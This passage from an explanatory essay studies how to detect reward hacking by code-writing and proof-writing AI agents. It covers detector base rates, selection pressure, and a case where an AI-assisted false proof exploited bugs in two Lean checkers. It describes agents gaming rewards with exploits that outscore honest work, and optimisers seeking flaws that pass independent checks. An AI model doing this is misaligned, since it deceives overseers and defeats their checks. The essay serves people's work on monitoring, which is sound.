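| Also an independent check with 95% recall and 0.1% false alarms | 86 | 5 | 94% |

The third row shows what a team should expect from adding a second measure of surprise. Both measures will rate a good new solution as strange, so they tend to raise the same false alarms. A check on whether the program works, such as a stricter grader that isn't part of the reward, is much more likely to make different mistakes. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, for instance, evaluates agents' kernels and algorithms on held-out tasks. A second check can't recover the ten exploits that the surprise detector missed, because it is run only on what that detector flagged.

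The base rate of exploits also varies widely. In their EvilGenie benchmark, Gabor and colleagues saw much more reward hacking on programming problems whose tests contradicted the instructions. If one in ten attempts at such a problem is an exploit, 67% of the same detector's flags are correct.

Selection by score raises the base rate further. Suppose that exploits outscore all honest attempts and that engineers keep the best of every 1,000 attempts. About 63% of these batches will contain at least one exploit, which will win. With the same detector, 97% of flags on winners will then be correct, compared with less than 2% of flags on attempts in general. The 97% assumes that the detector flags honest winners no more often than other honest attempts. Winners are probably odder than average, and if the detector flags half of the honest ones, the figure falls to 76%.

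### Second checks under optimisation

The calculation multiplies the error rates of two checks, which is valid if their mistakes are unrelated. An optimiser that can see both checks may search for the rare flawed solution that passes both. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. It passed Lean's own checker and nanoda, an independent one. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) explains that the proof exploited unrelated bugs in the two programs, one of them in a version of nanoda that was a week out of date.

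If proofs arrived at random, two checkers that each accept one false proof in 1,000 would both accept only one in a million. Kumar's proof was a deliberate demonstration, so that estimate doesn't apply to it. *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug a wager* says that anyone who reviewed the proof, including Claude, could find the cheat, but predicts that a false proof will survive such scrutiny within a year.

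Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubts that independent checkers are worth the memory they use. He knew of no case where one had caught an error that the main checker missed. Two days later de Moura reported that a further search, with help from an AI system at OpenAI, had found other mistakes in Lean's checker, all of which nanoda caught. This is good evidence that a second checker helps, though people found these mistakes by looking for them, not because a false proof had turned up in ordinary use.

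### Inspection or rejection

Even if only 2% of the attempts flagged by the surprise detector are exploits, a flagged attempt is about 18 times as likely to be an exploit as one picked at random, so an engineer who can read only 100 programs should start with the flagged ones. The engineer should focus on how each attempt got its score, which means checking whether a kernel actually computed its output or whether a proof's formal statement is the intended one.

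Rejecting every flagged attempt would discard 4,995 honest attempts to remove 90 exploits. Because the detector flags surprising attempts, the discarded honest ones would include most of the good ideas that the designers had not thought of. If the rejections also fed into the reward, training would teach the model to avoid such ideas, as it would have taught a Go program to avoid moves like AlphaGo's move 37.
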